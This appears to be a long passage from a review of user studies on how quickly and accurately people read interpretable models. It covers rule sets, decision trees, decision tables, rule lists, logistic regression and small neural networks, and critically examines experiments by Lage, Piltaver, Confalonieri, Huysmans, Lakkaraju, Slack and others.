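Most of the figures are similar, and readers were slower with explicit chunks all four times. Length is the exception, since each extra line added more than 3 seconds to response time in 2018 and about 1 second in 2019, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Narayanan and colleagues reported that added lines caused the biggest increases in response time, and in their clinical experiments lines did add more time than chunks over the range they tested.

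One possible reason is that length slows verification more than it slows prediction. Another is that the 2019 study kept each observation to three appearances. If longer rule sets in the 2018 study also had more lines that mentioned the observations, the time added by each line would have included time spent checking extra matches.

In the 2018 results, each repetition added 2.4 seconds in the recipe domain, which was statistically significant after correction, and 2.1 seconds in the clinical domain, which was not. Both figures lie inside the 2019 intervals, so they are consistent with the later null result. Averaging all four estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives about 2 seconds per repetition, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.0. The average is rough because the four experiments used different questions and rule sets, but it suggests that repetition slows readers slightly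 and that the 2019 experiments were too imprecise to detect the effect.

In the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell as rule sets got longer and rose as they gained chunks, and both trends were significant in the clinical domain. Narayanan and colleagues suggested that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully. The 2019 experiments did not replicate the improvement with chunks.

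### Why named concepts were slower

In both rounds, Lage and colleagues had predicted that naming a concept would save time, as putting a repeated calculation in its own function does for a programmer. They also cite earlier work in which named intermediate concepts sometimes helped readers of logic programs.

Explicit chunks slow readers down partly because each one adds a line. The explicit rule sets had three chunks on average, and so three extra lines. At the 2019 estimate of time per line, those lines account for about 3.5 of the 13.0 seconds in the clinical domain and 3.0 of the 7.9 in the recipe domain. At the higher 2018 estimate, they account for most of that year's effect (9.9 of 11.8 seconds and 11.3 of 15.3). How much of the slowdown comes from naming itself therefore depends on which estimate is right, and a definition that the reader must use may well take longer than a line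 the reader can skim.

The experiments also gave names little chance to help, because each explicit chunk appeared only twice. If two rules need a chunk with two conditions, writing it out in both takes four terms. Naming it takes five, because the definition contains the name and both conditions, and each rule contains the name. For a chunk with four conditions that six rules need, writing it out takes 24 terms and naming it takes 11. A name can also help by being familiar. Most people would learn something about the docking robot from the name "cornered" before reading its definition, but they couldn't guess from "coughing" that it is windy.

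Lage and colleagues suggested that readers may prefer one long line to two short ones when working out an answer, and called for follow-up studies with more familiar concepts that readers use more often. Until someone runs those studies, the finding applies only to arbitrary names that a reader sees once and uses once or twice, so it isn't a reason to avoid a well-chosen name in a long policy.

### How far the ranking holds

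Lage and colleagues concluded that chunks slow readers most, then size, then repetition, and that designers of learning algorithms should limit complexity in that order. There is good evidence that chunks and size slow readers, but weaker evidence for the order.

A chunk and a line aren't equal units, so comparing 6 seconds per chunk with 1 second per line has no obvious meaning. Comparing proportional changes is fairer. Both ranges were fivefold (from 2 to 10 lines and from 1 to 5 chunks), and over those ranges chunks still added between two and three times as much time as lines in the 2019 results. Whether lines or output terms slow readers more depends on the measure. One more output term adds more time than one more line, but it lengthens every rule, so in a ten-line set it adds ten terms to the page. Over the full ranges, lines add more time.

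The questions also required readers to use every chunk but let them skim most of the extra lines. Lage and colleagues made every chunk necessary so that people couldn't skim for the relevant one. It is therefore unsurprising that extra chunks slowed readers more than extra lines did. A fairer test would include chunks that are irrelevant to the question.

Varying the number of chunks may also be the closest the experiments came to testing something like depth. The technical report refers in one example to a "final chunk", which suggests that some chunks could depend on others. A reader would then have had to work out the first chunk before the second, much as in a tree. If so, part of the 6 seconds per chunk comes from the longer chain of reasoning rather than from the new concepts themselves.

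Another weakness is that Lage and colleagues hand-wrote only one rule set for each combination of levels and reused it, with different words, for all three question types. The repetition experiments therefore rest on four rule sets. If the relevant rule happened to be at the top of the set with four repetitions, readers would have found it quickly, and the regression would have shown the time saved as an effect of repetition. Recruiting more people would not have fixed this, because they would all have read the same four sets. Agreement between the recipe and clinical versions does not help much either, because they shared their logical structure, and a quirk in one would also have been in the other. It shows that the results hold for different people and vocabulary, but not for different rules. The 2018 round comes closer to an independent check, and there the order of lines and chunks changed.

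Ranking chunks above size and size above repetition also requires comparing experiments with different participants. Lage and colleagues posted the six experiments one after another, and defended this in a footnote on the grounds that they made no direct comparisons between experiments, but the ranking is such a comparison. The groups may well have been similar, since all came from the same website and passed the same kind of screening. Testing all the features in one experiment would have removed the doubt, but the session would have been too long for the website.

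The screening removed 533 of the 900 recruits, nearly all for failing the practice questions. Lage and colleagues thought lay people found the tasks hard because the tasks were designed with experts in mind. Each remaining participant saw both short and long rule sets, so the screening doesn't bias the comparison between them. But a hospital technician who would have failed the practice questions might take more than 6 extra seconds for each new concept, or get the answer wrong.

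One of their practical suggestions goes further than the evidence. They pointed out that algorithms for learning decision sets often penalise overlap between rules, equated this with limiting repeated terms, and proposed paying more attention to length and new concepts. But repetition and overlap are different. The docking robot's decision set mentions the battery in all four rules, yet no situation satisfies two of them. Deleting the battery condition from the second rule would reduce repetition but create an overlap. Even if repeated terms barely slow readers down, overlapping rules could still cause trouble.

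### Features that a count of terms misses

Two rules of the same length can differ in difficulty. *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations (2024)* reports an experiment in which 205 professional developers had to understand logical expressions like those that control program branches. The time they needed varied significantly between expressions of similar size. Expressions with more negations generally took longer, and double negations were especially difficult. For the docking robot, "the left side is blocked" should therefore be easier to use than "the left side is not clear", though both count as one term.

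Whether conditions are joined by "and" or "or" may matter less. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, while the number of lines and the length of the outputs did affect response time. The pilots also found that speed and accuracy depended on the position of the boxes on the screen, the colour of the text, the choice between rules and paragraphs, and the order of condition and conclusion ("if A: B" or "B if A"). The main experiments used the layout that had worked best, with conditions in blue and outputs in orange. Colour makes it easier to spot a relevant condition, so repetition or extra lines might slow readers more in plain black text.

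People's preferences are a poor substitute for these measurements. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* reports a crowdsourced study that found no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. This is compatible with the alien experiments, where people rated longer rule sets as harder. A longer rule may seem more convincing because it gives more reasons, but still take more time to apply.

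### Letting readers choose the model

Another way to find out which features matter is to search for the model that people can simulate fastest and then examine it. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) did this with decision trees in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. They trained 500 trees on each of two datasets and required a minimum accuracy, so that they could then choose by readability. One dataset was for classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and the other was for predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

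They scored each tree by how quickly people could predict its outputs:

score = (1/N) · Σ (cap − average response time on input n)

where N is the number of inputs shown and the cap is a generous upper limit on response time. An input on which people exceeded the cap on average contributed zero. Since measuring 500 trees would have taken far too long, they worked in rounds. In each round, the same small group answered eight questions about one tree. A statistical model then estimated the response times for the untested trees from those of similar trees that the group had already seen. For the next round, the researchers chose the tree with the lowest value of estimated time minus uncertainty. This favoured trees that looked fast, but also ones about which little was known yet.

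Response times fell over ten rounds. Practice could have caused this, so one person took the same quiz ten times and ended up only about 2 seconds faster, much less than the differences between trees. (One person is a thin basis for ruling practice out.)

For the mushroom data, the search arrived at trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest average paths, while for the census data it arrived at a tree that used the fewest input features. Lage and colleagues took this to mean that the measure of simplicity that matters to readers depends on the data. In their simulations, the best tree by one measure sometimes ranked very low by another, so using the wrong measure could mean choosing a poor tree. A rough estimate of the right measure from a few inputs could be more useful than an exact value of the wrong one.

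The difference between the datasets is suggestive at best. Only seven people took part for the census data and nine for the mushroom data, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The differences in response time were not statistically significant. Each search also tested only about ten trees, so a slightly different starting point might have led to a tree that was simple in some other way.

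They had first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, with a different group for each tree, and found the variation between people too large. A tree with a medium average path length took 33 people an average of 31.6 seconds per question, and one with a long average path length took 24 other people 30.9 seconds. The margin of error on that difference is more than 7 seconds either way, so longer paths could add several seconds or no time at all.

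If the relevant measure varies with the data and the reader, anyone who chooses a model by counting only rules or nodes will sometimes choose the wrong one. Sabbatini's *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems* (July 2026) proposed a formula that combines several features, including the number of rules, the number of conditions in each, alternatives joined by "or", and whether the rules must be read in order. Adjustable parameters represent how well a particular user tolerates each kind of complexity. Sabbatini applied the formula to rule bases with different structures. The formula counts "or" as a source of extra effort, which the pilot studies by Lage and colleagues did not detect, and it leaves out overlap between rules and the complexity of their outputs. In the 2019 experiments, adding an output term to each rule slowed readers more than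 adding a line did.

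## Which features of a decision tree slow readers down

Someone tracing one case through a decision tree can ignore every branch that the case doesn't take. A 2016 survey by Piltaver and colleagues therefore varied question depth (how far down the tree a reader must go to find a particular answer) separately from tree size. Question depth mattered most when people used the trees, but the number of leaves did when the same people rated whole trees.

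### The animal survey

The data covered 101 animals in seven classes, each described by its number of legs and 15 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has feathers or lays eggs. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and a branching factor of 2 to 4, the number of possible answers to each question. Readers had to reach leaves at depths from 1 to 7.

Piltaver and colleagues produced the basic tree with standard learning software and got larger ones by changing how much the software pruned. They built the smallest trees by hand because heavy pruning gave unnatural results. They made wider trees by merging attributes. For example, "Is it aquatic?" and "Does it breathe?" became one question with the answers "aquatic and doesn't breathe", "aquatic and breathes" and "lives on land". Wider trees therefore had fewer but more complicated questions on each path, so any effect of branching could be partly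 due to the more complicated questions.

Sixty-nine people took part, and 52 answered all 98 survey questions: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists. The other 17, nearly all students, did only the classification task. After each task, participants saw how they compared with the best, average and worst performers. In interviews afterwards, people said these comparisons had turned the survey into a competition, so the results come from motivated readers with a technical background.

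| Task | What readers did | Survey questions | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Worked out the tree's output for an animal | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Said which attributes must change, must stay the same or don't matter for a different output | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found the unusual property of some animals in a class | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

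Another 19 survey questions asked for opinions about the trees.

Correcting the validation score for guessing lowers it from 96% to 92%. Validation was also slightly faster than classification, whereas in Lage and colleagues' alien experiments, verification questions took longer than prediction questions. Practice may explain part of this difference, because people in both studies were faster on whichever of the two types came later.

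### Experts and students

Experts got 99% of the classification questions right, with a median time of 13 seconds. Students took about 2 seconds longer and made three times as many errors. The gap in accuracy was much wider on the harder tasks. Experts got 96% right when explaining, compared with 83% for students, and 89% when looking for unusual properties, compared with 64%. Experts were also about 3 seconds faster at looking for unusual properties. The two groups did equally well at validation.

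Piltaver and colleagues suggested that basic knowledge of decision trees is not enough for finding unusual properties, and warned that studies using only students could give biased results. However, the experts all had doctorates in data mining, so they had more years of education than the students as well as more practice with trees. The groups' results also overlapped, with the best students matching some of the best experts.

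### The effect of question depth

Piltaver and colleagues isolated each feature by comparing survey questions that differed by one step in that feature and matched on the others. For question depth, they might compare a question about an animal whose leaf was at depth 2 with one about an animal whose leaf was at depth 3, in a tree with the same number of leaves and branching factor.

In the classification task, greater question depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 tests and rated difficulty in 16 of 18. If depth had no effect, about one test in 18 would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. The effect was therefore consistent, but these counts don't measure how many seconds each extra question added. Depth had no effect on classification accuracy, which was already close to the maximum. In the other three tasks, accuracy fell as depth increased, but not statistically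 significantly.

Extra leaves slowed readers only when the survey question was not trivial. This makes sense if most of the extra leaves are on paths the reader doesn't take. They can still slow the reader somewhat, probably because a bigger drawing takes longer to navigate. In validation and discovery, the number of leaves was closer in importance to question depth, since those tasks require looking at more than one path. Branching likewise had some effect only on the harder survey questions.

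Piltaver and colleagues concluded that tree depth, unlike question depth, has little influence of its own, but they based this on much less evidence than their result on question depth. Tree depth largely follows from the number of leaves and the branching factor, so they had few pairs of trees that differed only in depth, and they left it out of the timed comparisons. They showed people two nine-leaf trees, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4, and asked which was more comprehensible. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average answer was 0.15. Only 29% saw more than a slight difference, and they were split about evenly over which tree was more comprehensible.

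This result is still plausible for someone tracing a single case, because a tree can have one very deep path that almost no case follows. Its depth would then be a poor predictor of how long readers usually take.

### Negation, layout and names

Some of the survey's advice on presentation comes from measured performance and some from stated preference. The advice on negation comes from measured performance. People took longer, made more errors and rated the task as harder when they checked a negated statement against a tree than when they checked a positive one. Negation had a larger effect than question depth, leaves or branching.

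Piltaver and colleagues put negation in the statements that people checked and kept the trees the same, yet they concluded that designers should avoid negation in models. To answer "Is it true that a turning robot does not have a low battery?", a reader has to work out what the question means before looking at the tree. The advice is still reasonable, because *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations* found that developers also took longer over program-like conditions with more negations.

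Piltaver and colleagues tested layout, names and drawing style by showing two trees side by side and asking which was more comprehensible. A score of 3 means the version in the left column was much more comprehensible, and 0 means no difference.

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured drawing from the program Orange | Plain text | 2.31 |
| Tree with 4 leaves | Tree with 10 leaves | 1.92 |
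| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Drawing from Orange | Drawing from the program Weka | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order | 0.56 |

Each score comes from one pair of trees, and nobody timed people using the less popular versions. Familiarity probably raised some of the scores. Participants had answered 79 survey questions about trees in the Orange style before they compared drawing styles, and Piltaver and colleagues acknowledged that this may have biased people towards it. The plain-text result still deserves some attention because papers often print policies as indented text. A preference of 2.31 out of 3 is too large to dismiss as habit, but it doesn't measure how many seconds or errors a drawing would save.

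People like meaningful names and find a tree that uses them easier to remember, but such names also let readers answer from general knowledge instead of following the tree. A timed comparison of meaningful and meaningless names would therefore have to include cases where the tree's output is surprising.

### Why judging a tree differs from using it

Participants also rated 11 trees on a five-level scale from very easy to very difficult to comprehend. The average ratings correlated almost perfectly with the number of leaves (0.97) and strongly with the total number of nodes (0.88), but less with tree depth (0.57) and branching factor (0.17). With only 11 trees, the 95% interval around 0.57 runs from just below zero to 0.87, so depth could be almost irrelevant to the ratings or fairly important. Among trees with the same number of leaves, depth had no consistent effect.

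The number of leaves thus predicts ratings very well but has a modest effect on the time people need to classify a case, because rating involves more of the tree than classifying does. Suppose a designer adds twenty leaves to the docking tree, all under "battery above 20%". A reader asked about a robot at 15% still makes one comparison, but a reader rating the tree sees a drawing six times larger.

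The wording of the scale also encouraged people to think about the whole tree. At one level, the reader could easily remember the tree and "explain it to another person without looking at the figure". Explaining a tree from memory means recalling every leaf, including those that a particular case never reaches. In Lipton's terms, the ratings are about simulating the whole model, whereas the classification task only requires a single output.

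Piltaver and colleagues collected the ratings after the tasks so that people would judge the trees from experience. The difference therefore can't be explained by people rating trees they had never used. A designer who wants an operator to predict the next action should look mainly at the depth of the relevant leaves. If the goal is for an engineer to check the whole policy, the designer should look at the number of leaves.

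### Two formulas for comprehensibility

Piltaver and colleagues proposed two metrics that take account of the paths as well as the leaves. The depth sum adds up the depths of all the leaves:

c₁ = Σ w_l · d_l

Here d_l is the depth of leaf l, and w_l is a weight that the designer can use to make some leaves count more. The branching sum replaces the depth with the total number of possible answers to the questions along the path:

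c₂ = Σ w_l · (sum of b_i over the questions i on the path to leaf l)

where b_i is the number of possible answers to question i. With every weight set to 1, the docking tree gives these values.

| Leaf | Questions on the path | Possible answers, added along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 | 2 |
| Go forward | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Turn left | 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Turn right | 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
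| Total | c₁ = 9 | c₂ = 18 |

The second total is twice the first, as it is for every tree whose questions all have two answers. Every b_i is then 2, so a path with d_l questions adds up to 2d_l. With equal weights, summing over the leaves gives c₂ = Σ 2d_l = 2c₁. The second total is also twice the first with any other weights, as long as both formulas use the same ones. The two metrics therefore always rank yes-or-no trees in the same order.

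The depth sum and the branching sum differ for wider trees. A nine-leaf tree with three answers to each question can have all its leaves at depth 2, which gives a depth sum of 18 and a branching sum of 54. The most balanced yes-or-no tree with nine leaves has seven leaves at depth 3 and two at depth 4, which gives a depth sum of 29 and a branching sum of 58. The wide tree therefore scores much better on depth sum, but the two trees are nearly equal on branching sum. When participants compared a wide nine-leaf tree with a yes-or-no version, about 42% saw little or no difference, and the rest were evenly split between the two. This may be why the branching sum correlated better with the ratings, at 0.90 against 0.74 for the depth sum.

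Neither formula did better than simply counting leaves. Weighting each leaf by its share of the cases raised the branching sum's correlation to 0.94, still slightly below 0.97, although 11 trees can't separate figures that close together. Piltaver and colleagues saw the main advantage of the formulas in the weights. A designer can give more weight to an important output, or to common cases, in line with their recommendation to put the most common cases near the top of the tree. (With case shares as weights, the depth sum is the average path length of Wu and colleagues, 2.1 for the docking robot, and for a policy the shares would depend on how often it visits each leaf.)

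A more serious weakness is that Piltaver and colleagues justified both formulas by the effect of question depth on time and difficulty, but tested them against ratings of whole trees, where question depth plays no part. A direct test would compare the weighted depth sum with the average time people take on a representative set of cases.

### Choosing questions that people understand

A reader also has to understand the questions along the path. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019) tested in *TREPAN Reloaded* whether trees become easier to use if their questions involve more general concepts. They started with Trepan, a 1990s algorithm that distils a neural network into a decision tree using examples labelled by the network. They added an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a subject from general to specific. For loans, it might place "gender" under "quality" and "female" under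 "gender".

The modified algorithm computes how specific each concept is:

IC = 1 − log(number of concepts under it) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

In a small example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has 2 concepts under it, counting itself and the empty concept, so its information content (IC) is 1 − log 2 / log 13, or 0.73. A very general concept has an IC close to 0. When the algorithm chooses the next question for the tree, it multiplies each candidate's information gain (how well the question separates the outputs) by 1 − IC. A question about loan applicants would keep 27% of its information gain, so it would appear in the tree only if it was much more informative than the alternatives.

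Confalonieri and colleagues made 12 trees from data on loans and heart disease, half with the ontology and half without. The largest trees had up to 30 questions. Each of the 63 participants used the six trees on either loans or heart disease. In the classification task, they worked out a tree's output for a case. In the inspection task, they judged statements, such as that a man's level of education affects his eligibility for a loan.

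| | Standard Trepan | With ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, correct | 87% | 94% |
| Classification, average time | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| Inspection, correct | 78% | 90% |
| Inspection, average time | 35.9 s | 26.6 s |

People were also more confident with the ontology trees and rated them as easier to understand. The trees' fidelity, the share of cases in which they match the network, fell by only about 0.1 percentage points for loans and 1.1 for heart disease. The 19-second difference in classification time probably exaggerates the benefit, because the times for standard trees had a standard deviation of 61 seconds, which suggests that a few very slow answers raised the average. People were still significantly faster with the ontology trees when the times were analysed on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of such answers.

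General concepts may not have caused the improvement, because the analysis allowed for the complexity of each tree as a whole but not for question depth. If the cases happened to end at shallower leaves in the ontology trees, people would have answered faster whatever the questions were about. With only six trees of each kind, a few chance differences in depth could affect the result. The participants were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of the 63 had a doctorate. Less educated readers might gain more from familiar concepts, or they might struggle with both kinds of tree.

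Confalonieri and colleagues found that more complex trees made people slower and significantly less accurate. They measured complexity with a formula, based on the results of Piltaver and colleagues, that combines the number of leaves with the branches on the paths to them. In the animal survey, size and depth had little measurable effect on accuracy, but its largest trees had only about a third as many questions as the largest in the Confalonieri study.

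Weyde (2020), in *Understandable Explanations for Black-Box Models*, reported that complexity slowed people more during inspection than during classification. This fits the tasks, since classifying a case means following one path through the tree, while checking whether education ever matters for men means looking at many. The response-time evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.0044 suggests, because the reported F statistic (4.06) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044. The confidence ratings showed the same pattern much more clearly.

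### Predicting comprehension from the tree

Researchers can learn from experiments which trees people understand, instead of fixing a formula in advance. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) did this in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, where they used decision trees to teach people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. They had to decide which rules to include. More rules convey more medical knowledge but can overload the learner.

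People's comprehension correlated with the trees' characteristics. Cohen Arbiv and colleagues used these results to train a machine-learning model that predicts how well people will understand a given tree, and used its predictions to choose which tree to teach. Choosing trees this way significantly improved both understanding and performance in further experiments on Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel disease.

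The second disease makes the result more convincing, because a model fitted to one set of trees could easily have failed on another. But the aim was for people to classify cases themselves after training, so they had to learn and remember the rules. The best tree might be different for someone who has it in front of them. A large tree with short paths to the common cases could be hard to memorise but quick to use.

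### Paths with unequal questions

Question depth counts every question on a path equally. This was a fair approximation in the animal survey, because most questions had a yes-or-no answer that the reader could look up in a table. A robot's controller, however, mostly compares numbers with thresholds. Piltaver and colleagues wanted their results confirmed on numerical data, for example from medicine.

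Numerical trees often test the same reading more than once. A larger docking tree might ask whether the obstacle is more than 0.5 m away and, if not, whether it is more than 0.2 m away. Both questions test the same attribute, so the reader could summarise a "no" followed by a "yes" as "between 0.2 and 0.5 m". *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, by Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, proposed measuring trees by the average number of attributes needed to explain an output. By that measure, the two questions count as one. Someone tracing the tree still makes both comparisons, though the second is probably quicker because they have already found the distance.

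Some conditions on a path aren't needed to explain the output. Suppose the docking tree first tested whether the left side was clear, then tested the battery on both branches. A robot with a low battery would dock either way, so the battery alone explains the output, but a reader following the tree would have to check both conditions. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that for some functions every decision tree has such paths, and that the number of redundant conditions can be arbitrarily large. Its experiments also found redundant conditions throughout trees built by different learning algorithms. Removing these conditions shortens the explanation of an output, but someone tracing the original tree must still check them.

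Recent methods produce trees whose questions vary more in length and complexity. *ACT* (2025) describes trees with questions in ordinary language, which average between 78 and 155 characters depending on the dataset. Predictions typically needed about three questions, and datasets with longer questions tended to have shorter paths, because a long question can cover several attributes at once. *Literati* (2026) presents trees in which a question can divide an attribute's values in a more complicated way than a single threshold does. On one dataset, such a tree needed 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40.

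Halving the number of leaves should help someone who reads the whole tree, as long as the questions in the smaller tree are not much harder. Someone predicting one output follows a single path, which would be only about one question shorter if both trees were balanced. If the questions in the smaller tree took slightly longer to answer, that could cancel out the time saved.

The animal survey's other limit is the size of its trees. Piltaver and colleagues cautioned against applying their results to large trees, and on average participants rated none of the trees as difficult to comprehend. No one had to reach a leaf deeper than depth 7. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, the size that Ringer and Tokic started from before pruning, every leaf is at depth 10, and a drawing of the tree would not fit legibly on one screen. Readers would have to scroll or turn pages to follow a path, which could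 slow them down in ways that can't be observed with an 11-leaf tree.

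## Trees compared with rules, tables, equations and neural networks

The same policy can be written as a tree, a rule list, a table or an equation, and a designer has to choose one before deciding how many leaves or lines to allow. Several experiments have compared these formats, but most changed other things too, so the format that did best may have had fewer rules or easier arithmetic as well as a better layout.

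### Decision tables

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known comparison in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*. They gave inexperienced users decision tables, yes-or-no decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, so applying it takes arithmetic. Participants used the models to answer questions, such as what the output would be for a given case, and said how confident they were in each answer.

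People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats. Afterwards, they also voted tables the easiest to use. Larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. By contrast, Piltaver and colleagues found no effect of size or depth on classification accuracy in the animal survey, where nearly every answer was right.

Printing the docking policy as a table suggests why tables did so well.

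| Battery | Nearest obstacle | Left side | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20% | Any | Any | Dock |
| Above 20% | More than 0.5 m | Any | Go forward |
| Above 20% | At most 0.5 m | Clear | Turn left |
| Above 20% | At most 0.5 m | Not clear | Turn right |

In the table, each reading has its own column, so the reader always knows where to find it. The rows exclude one another and cover every case, so the reader can stop at the first match. Someone who wants to know when the robot turns left can also read the answer off one row, whereas in the tree they would have to trace the path back up from the leaf. The table's advantage is probably smaller for predicting an action, because the tree takes at most three comparisons.

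Tables also get large quickly. With n yes-or-no inputs, a full table has 2ⁿ rows, which is 8 for three inputs and 1,024 for ten. Entries such as "any" merge many of these rows, but they help less when the relevant inputs vary with the situation. For example, a tree can include a question about the docking station on the low-battery branch only, while a table needs a whole column for it, filled mostly with "any".

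Not all studies have favoured tables. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness* describes an experiment with DEX, a program for building expert systems, that compared tables of aggregated rules, decision trees, three-dimensional graphs and lists of regression weights. Participants rated the trees clearly best on comprehensibility, clarity and difficulty. The tables may have looked quite different from those Huysmans and colleagues used, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

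Experience can also change the ranking. In *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables* (1993), 30 undergraduates learned to write both formats over eight weeks. After four weeks, their tables covered the possible cases more consistently than their rules. After eight weeks, their rules were more complete and more often correct than their tables, but they still preferred tables and thought them easier. Writing a model is a different skill from reading one, but studies of reading that test only beginners could miss a similar reversal.

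### Rule lists and decision sets

Lakkaraju and colleagues argued that rule lists are hard to read because each rule depends on the ones above it, and they tested this with users. On multiple-choice questions about decision boundaries, the points where a model's output changes from one class to another, people were 17% more accurate and 22% faster with decision sets than with rule lists. Participants also described in writing everyone the model would put in a class, such as patients with depression. On this task, they were three times more accurate with decision sets, and used 74% fewer words and 71% less time.

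One of the paper's example lists, for medical diagnosis, shows the likely mechanism. The first rule covers smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and the second covers everyone else at risk of depression. The third assigns "diabetes" to anyone remaining who is at least 60 and has a body-mass score of at least 0.2. To work out who that includes, a reader has to combine all three rules and notice that the first excludes every smoker with a respiratory illness in this age group, since anyone over 60 is also over 50.

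Most participants instead described both formats as a collection of possible conditions, which is correct for a decision set but not for a list. The same mistake with the docking list would be to say that the robot turns left whenever its left side is clear, when it actually goes forward if the floor ahead is also open.

Lakkaraju and colleagues account for this dependence when they measure rule length. To get the length of a rule in a list, they add its conditions to those of every rule above it. Their example list has 10 conditions in total and the decision set printed beside it has 18, but by this measure the list's rules average 6.7 conditions and the set's average 2.6.

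The cumulative measure suits the task of describing a class but overstates the work of forward simulation. To diagnose one patient with the list, a reader reads down to the first rule that applies and stops, without combining the earlier rules into one description. This takes at most 10 condition checks. With the set, the reader must consider all seven rules and may then need the default or the tie-breaker. A list could therefore be the better format for predicting single outputs, even though people describe it badly.

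*No silver bullet* gives an example in which the output of a list is easy to find but the reason for it is not. The model has five yes-or-no inputs, x₁ to x₅.

1. If x₁ and x₂ are both false, output 0.
2. Otherwise, if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false, output 1.
3. Otherwise, if all five are true, output 1.
4. Otherwise, if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₄ is false, output 1.
5. Otherwise, if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, output 1.
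6. Otherwise, output 0.

The output is 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both true. If the other three inputs are also true, rule 3 gives that output, and all five inputs seem to matter. If at least one of the three is false, rule 2, 4 or 5 gives the same output. A reader could predict every output of this list correctly without noticing that x₃, x₄ and x₅ never affect the result.

The models in the user study differed in content as well as format, because different algorithms had learned them. On the medical data, the decision set had 12 rules and covered all six diseases. The competing Bayesian decision list had 11 rules, but none for two rare blood cancers. If people describe a disease badly when the model has no rule for it, the missing rule is at least part of the cause. A fairer test would present the same logic in both formats.

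### Trees, equations and small networks

The largest of these experiments, by Slack and colleagues in 2019, compared decision trees with logistic regression and neural networks. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In the experiment, the output was "yes" if that number was at least 0.5. A neural network does a similar calculation in each of several units and passes the results to further units.

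Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram and the other two models as worksheets with blanks to fill in. Each person used all three models in random order, and each model was trained on different data. After working out a model's output, they answered a "what if" question in which one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

The table shows how many of the 930 participants gave correct answers.

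| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" output | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Random guessing would give 50% in each of the first two rows and 25% in the last. Trees did clearly better than the other models on every measure. Logistic regression did significantly better than the network on "what if" questions and on getting both answers right, but not on predicting the original output.

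Many people had trouble even with the trees. Their accuracy of 77% falls to 54% after the standard correction for guessing, whereas participants in the animal survey made almost no classification errors. Slack and colleagues recruited members of the public with at least a high-school education, while the animal survey used students and computing specialists. The trees in the Slack study were also deeper, with leaves at depth 10 or more, and participants had to compare numbers such as −80 with thresholds instead of checking whether an animal had feathers. Trees may work well for experts when they are small but still be too hard for many people when they are large and abstract.

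Slack and colleagues concluded that people could not answer "what if" questions about the networks, because 499 correct answers out of 930 was not significantly better than chance. That conclusion depends on a strict correction, in which they multiplied each p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered. The p-value is 0.78 with the correction and about 0.03 without it. People probably did slightly better than guessing, though not by enough to be useful.

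People were more likely to get the "what if" question right if they had worked out the network's original output correctly. Of the 556 who had, 337 (61%) got the "what if" question right, compared with 162 (43%) of the 374 who got the original output wrong. Some of this difference is probably due to skill, but people who had made a mistake also had a faulty worksheet in front of them when they answered the second question.

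Some of the network questions had a shortcut for participants with a correct worksheet. In one example, the input called a changed from −85 to −89. The worksheet showed three units in the second layer, each of which passed on zero unless its total was positive. Two had totals of about −221 and −85, and the third's output did not depend on its inputs. A change this small could not bring either total above zero, so the answer had to stay the same. A reader who understood the worksheet could see this without redoing any multiplication, but the study gave participants no training in how networks work.

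For every type of model, people spent much less time on "what if" questions than on the original calculation. Slack and colleagues took this as a sign that people were reasoning about the change rather than starting again. Some people may have guessed on the neural networks, where accuracy was close to chance. The original calculation for a network sometimes took more than 30 minutes.

The choice of data probably made the trees harder to read. Logistic regression classified all of the test data correctly, so a single straight boundary separated "yes" from "no". Slack and colleagues had rotated three of the four datasets, which would typically slant that boundary. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate a slanted line with a staircase of small steps. This may be why one of their trees had a leaf at depth 10 with only two inputs. Logistic regression needs just two multiplications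 to classify the same data. The trees' lead might have been larger on data with boundaries that suit trees.

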